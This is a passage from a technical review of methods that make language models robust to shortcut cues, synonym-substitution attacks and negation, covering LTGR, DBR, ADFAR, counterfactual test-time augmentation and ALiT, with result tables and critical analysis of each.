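| FEVER, balanced | 54.0 | 57.9 | 55.1 | 59.2 |

LTGR and DBR both preserve ordinary accuracy, which many alternatives don't. Product of experts, for example, trains the main model alongside a model that uses only the cues, so that the main model learns mainly what the cues can't explain. In Du and colleagues' comparison, it scored 58.6 percent on HANS but lost 2 points on ordinary MultiNLI pairs. The gains from LTGR and DBR are modest, though. Guessing would score 50 percent on HANS and the balanced FEVER pairs, and even the improved models score less than 10 points above that on the FEVER pairs.

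Some of LTGR's benefit does not come from finding cues. When Du and colleagues assigned the scores to training examples at random, accuracy on HANS still rose to 55.3 percent, an increase of more than half the full gain. Accuracy on the hard pairs fell to 73.7 percent, so finding the right examples matters there. LTGR also only partly removed the effect of the quotation mark they had planted in entailed training pairs. With the mark in every test hypothesis, the model trained with LTGR got 30.5 percent of contradictions and 17.5 percent of neutral pairs right, compared with none without LTGR.

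None of these tests inserts a negation, and DBR could make under-reaction worse. In Li and colleagues' list of the influential words most strongly linked to contradiction in MultiNLI, the top three are "not", "no" and "never". In most MultiNLI contradictions with a negation, the negation determines the label. Masking it and requiring the same prediction trains the model to answer "contradiction" even when it can't see the word that makes the label correct. The method makes sense only when the masked word is irrelevant. Li and colleagues recognise the general problem, with the example of masking "excellent" in a film review, and introduced soft masking partly to limit it. Inserting negations that change the label would test whether soft masking is enough.

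### Changing the input at the time of use

Some defences alter the text before a finished model classifies it. An older example is ADFAR, which Bao, Wang and Zhao (2021) introduced in *Defending Pre-trained Language Models from Adversarial Word Substitution Without Performance Sacrifice*. It builds on the finding that synonym attacks usually replace words with rarer ones:

1. A detector, which shares the classifier's network, judges whether an attacker has altered the text.
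2. If so, the program selects rare words and some random others, up to 30 percent of the text.
3. It replaces each with a randomly chosen synonym, favouring common ones.
4. The classifier reads the new text and gives its final answer.

The random choice makes it harder for an attacker to find a reliable replacement by trial and error. Under a TextFooler attack, BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI was 11.3 percent without ADFAR and 67.8 percent with it. Accuracy on unattacked examples fell from 84.0 to 82.6 percent. ADFAR also trains BERT on examples of the attack, so the replacements account for only part of the gain.

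ADFAR offers little protection against an inserted "not". Bao and colleagues exclude stop words, very common words that many language programs filter out, and standard stop-word lists include "not". The detector also learned to recognise synonym attacks, which leave different traces. Even if it flagged a negated sentence, replacing the other words with common synonyms wouldn't make the classifier handle "not" correctly.

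A more recent method requires no retraining. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, use a second model to write versions of the input in which the shortcut feature differs, then take a weighted average of the main model's predictions. They prove that the best predictor that doesn't depend on the shortcut is a weighted average of this kind. Its weights depend on the training data, so they generally can't be calculated from the finished model and unlabelled test texts. Their practical version therefore chooses among several weightings, and it performed nearly as well as models fine-tuned on balanced data.

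Averaging over versions of an input with and without a feature works if the feature doesn't affect the answer. It could help with "and false is not true", which would need only a small further edit to stay true without "not". With "I didn't love the food", averaging would remove the negation information that determines the label.

### Correcting confident answers

Yoon and colleagues designed a training method, ALiT (Adaptive Logit Inversion Training), to strengthen the correction that is too weak when a model repeats an answer such as "Madrid" despite the negation. ALiT changes the model itself by training it to amplify its own response to the negation, whereas the experiments that disabled attention intervened in a running model.

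Let z(x) be the original model's logits for the first token of the answer to a plain question x, and z(x′) its logits after the negated version. The training target is

- target = z(x) + β × [z(x′) − z(x)], with β at least 1.

Suppose that "Madrid" scores 10 and "Paris" 6 after the plain question, and that the negation changes these scores to 8 and 7, so "Madrid" still scores higher. ALiT multiplies the changes by a factor β large enough for another answer to lead by as much as the original answer did, which is 4 points here. "Madrid" then scores 10 − 2β and "Paris" 6 + β, so β has to be about 2.7. If "Madrid" had started at 14, with the same changes, β would have to be about 5.3. The correction is therefore larger when the model is more confident, with β capped at 20.

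The complete objective also discourages changes to plain questions:

- loss = difference between the model's probabilities after x′ and the target probabilities + 4 × change in the model's answers to x.

Both terms use KL divergence, another measure of the difference between probabilities. Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3-12B on 14,951 pairs of questions from PopQA and compared ALiT with three standard methods:

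- Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of a specified alternative, which they took from another question of the same kind.
- Unlikelihood training only lowers the probability of the original answer.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model to prefer the alternative to the original answer.

All three included the same penalty for changing answers to plain questions. In the table, "right type" is the share of changed answers that belong to the right category, such as cities. Diversity is 100 minus the percentage of answers within a category that match the model's most common answer. The last column averages four tests of general ability.

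| Method | PopQA: changed | PopQA: right type | PopQA: diversity | Other sources: changed | Other sources: right type | Other sources: diversity | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1 | 99.7 | 90.9 | 46.9 | 96.6 | 80.1 | 78.0 |
| ALiT | 96.6 | 99.9 | 86.5 | 85.0 | 97.6 | 76.3 | 77.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 96.8 | 100.0 | 8.0 | 86.5 | 99.1 | 39.1 | 77.0 |
| Unlikelihood | 100.0 | 54.0 | 75.2 | 89.4 | 57.7 | 84.5 | 78.0 |
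| DPO | 100.0 | 42.8 | 73.6 | 99.2 | 52.6 | 83.7 | 77.4 |

Answer change, on which DPO scores best and ALiT worst of the four, also counts new answers of the wrong type. Multiplying the first two columns gives the share of PopQA cases in which the model switched to an answer of the right type. This share is 58 percent for the untrained model and 96 percent for ALiT. Unlikelihood training and DPO made the model worse on this measure, lowering the share to 54 and 43 percent.

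The reason is fairly clear for unlikelihood training, because its objective for negated questions doesn't indicate what the model should answer instead. DPO does receive a suitable alternative, but it rewards the gap between the two answers, which the model can widen by making "Madrid" very improbable without making "Paris" probable.

After supervised fine-tuning, the model's most common answer made up about 92 percent of its answers in a typical PopQA category, which gives a diversity score of 8.0. The training alternatives were varied, so lopsided examples don't explain the repetition. The model may have learned to assign many cities similar probabilities. Always choosing the most likely one would then produce the same city each time, which fails when the question rules that city out. When the original answer was the model's most common answer, fine-tuning reduced answer change from 34.2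 to 18.8 percent, while ALiT raised it to 40.2 percent. For other questions, fine-tuning raised answer change from 53.2 to 94.8 percent, and ALiT raised it to 67.1 percent.

These last figures for ALiT are hard to reconcile with the table, because no average of 40.2 and 67.1 can reach 85 percent. Yoon and colleagues may have weighted the sources differently in the two analyses, but they don't explain the discrepancy. The table clearly shows ALiT's advantage in diversity, but the size of its improvement is less certain.

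A low error rate on negated facts can mislead in the same way. *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* also used LAMA-Neg, in which a model fills a blank in a negated statement and makes an error if it gives the word that correctly completes the original statement. After RoBERTa-large trained on both exercises together, its error rate on one set of facts fell from 14.3 to 0.8 percent, but its accuracy on the original statements also fell, from 15.5 to 3.7 percent. A model that no longer produces the right word for the original statement can't wrongly repeat it in the negated one. ALiT did not show this problem, since Gemma's accuracy on plain questions stayed the same or rose slightly.

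ALiT's results on the other five sources show that it carries over to new subjects, including questions about images. They don't show that it carries over to new forms of negation, because the training and test questions used the same four negation expressions. Every negated question also required a new answer, so the model could have learned to change its answer whenever it saw one of these expressions. Yoon and colleagues didn't include negated questions that keep the same answer, such as "Which city, not Barcelona, is the capital of Spain?", where the answer is still "Madrid". Their results therefore can't rule out that ALiT replaces some under-reaction to negation with over-reaction.
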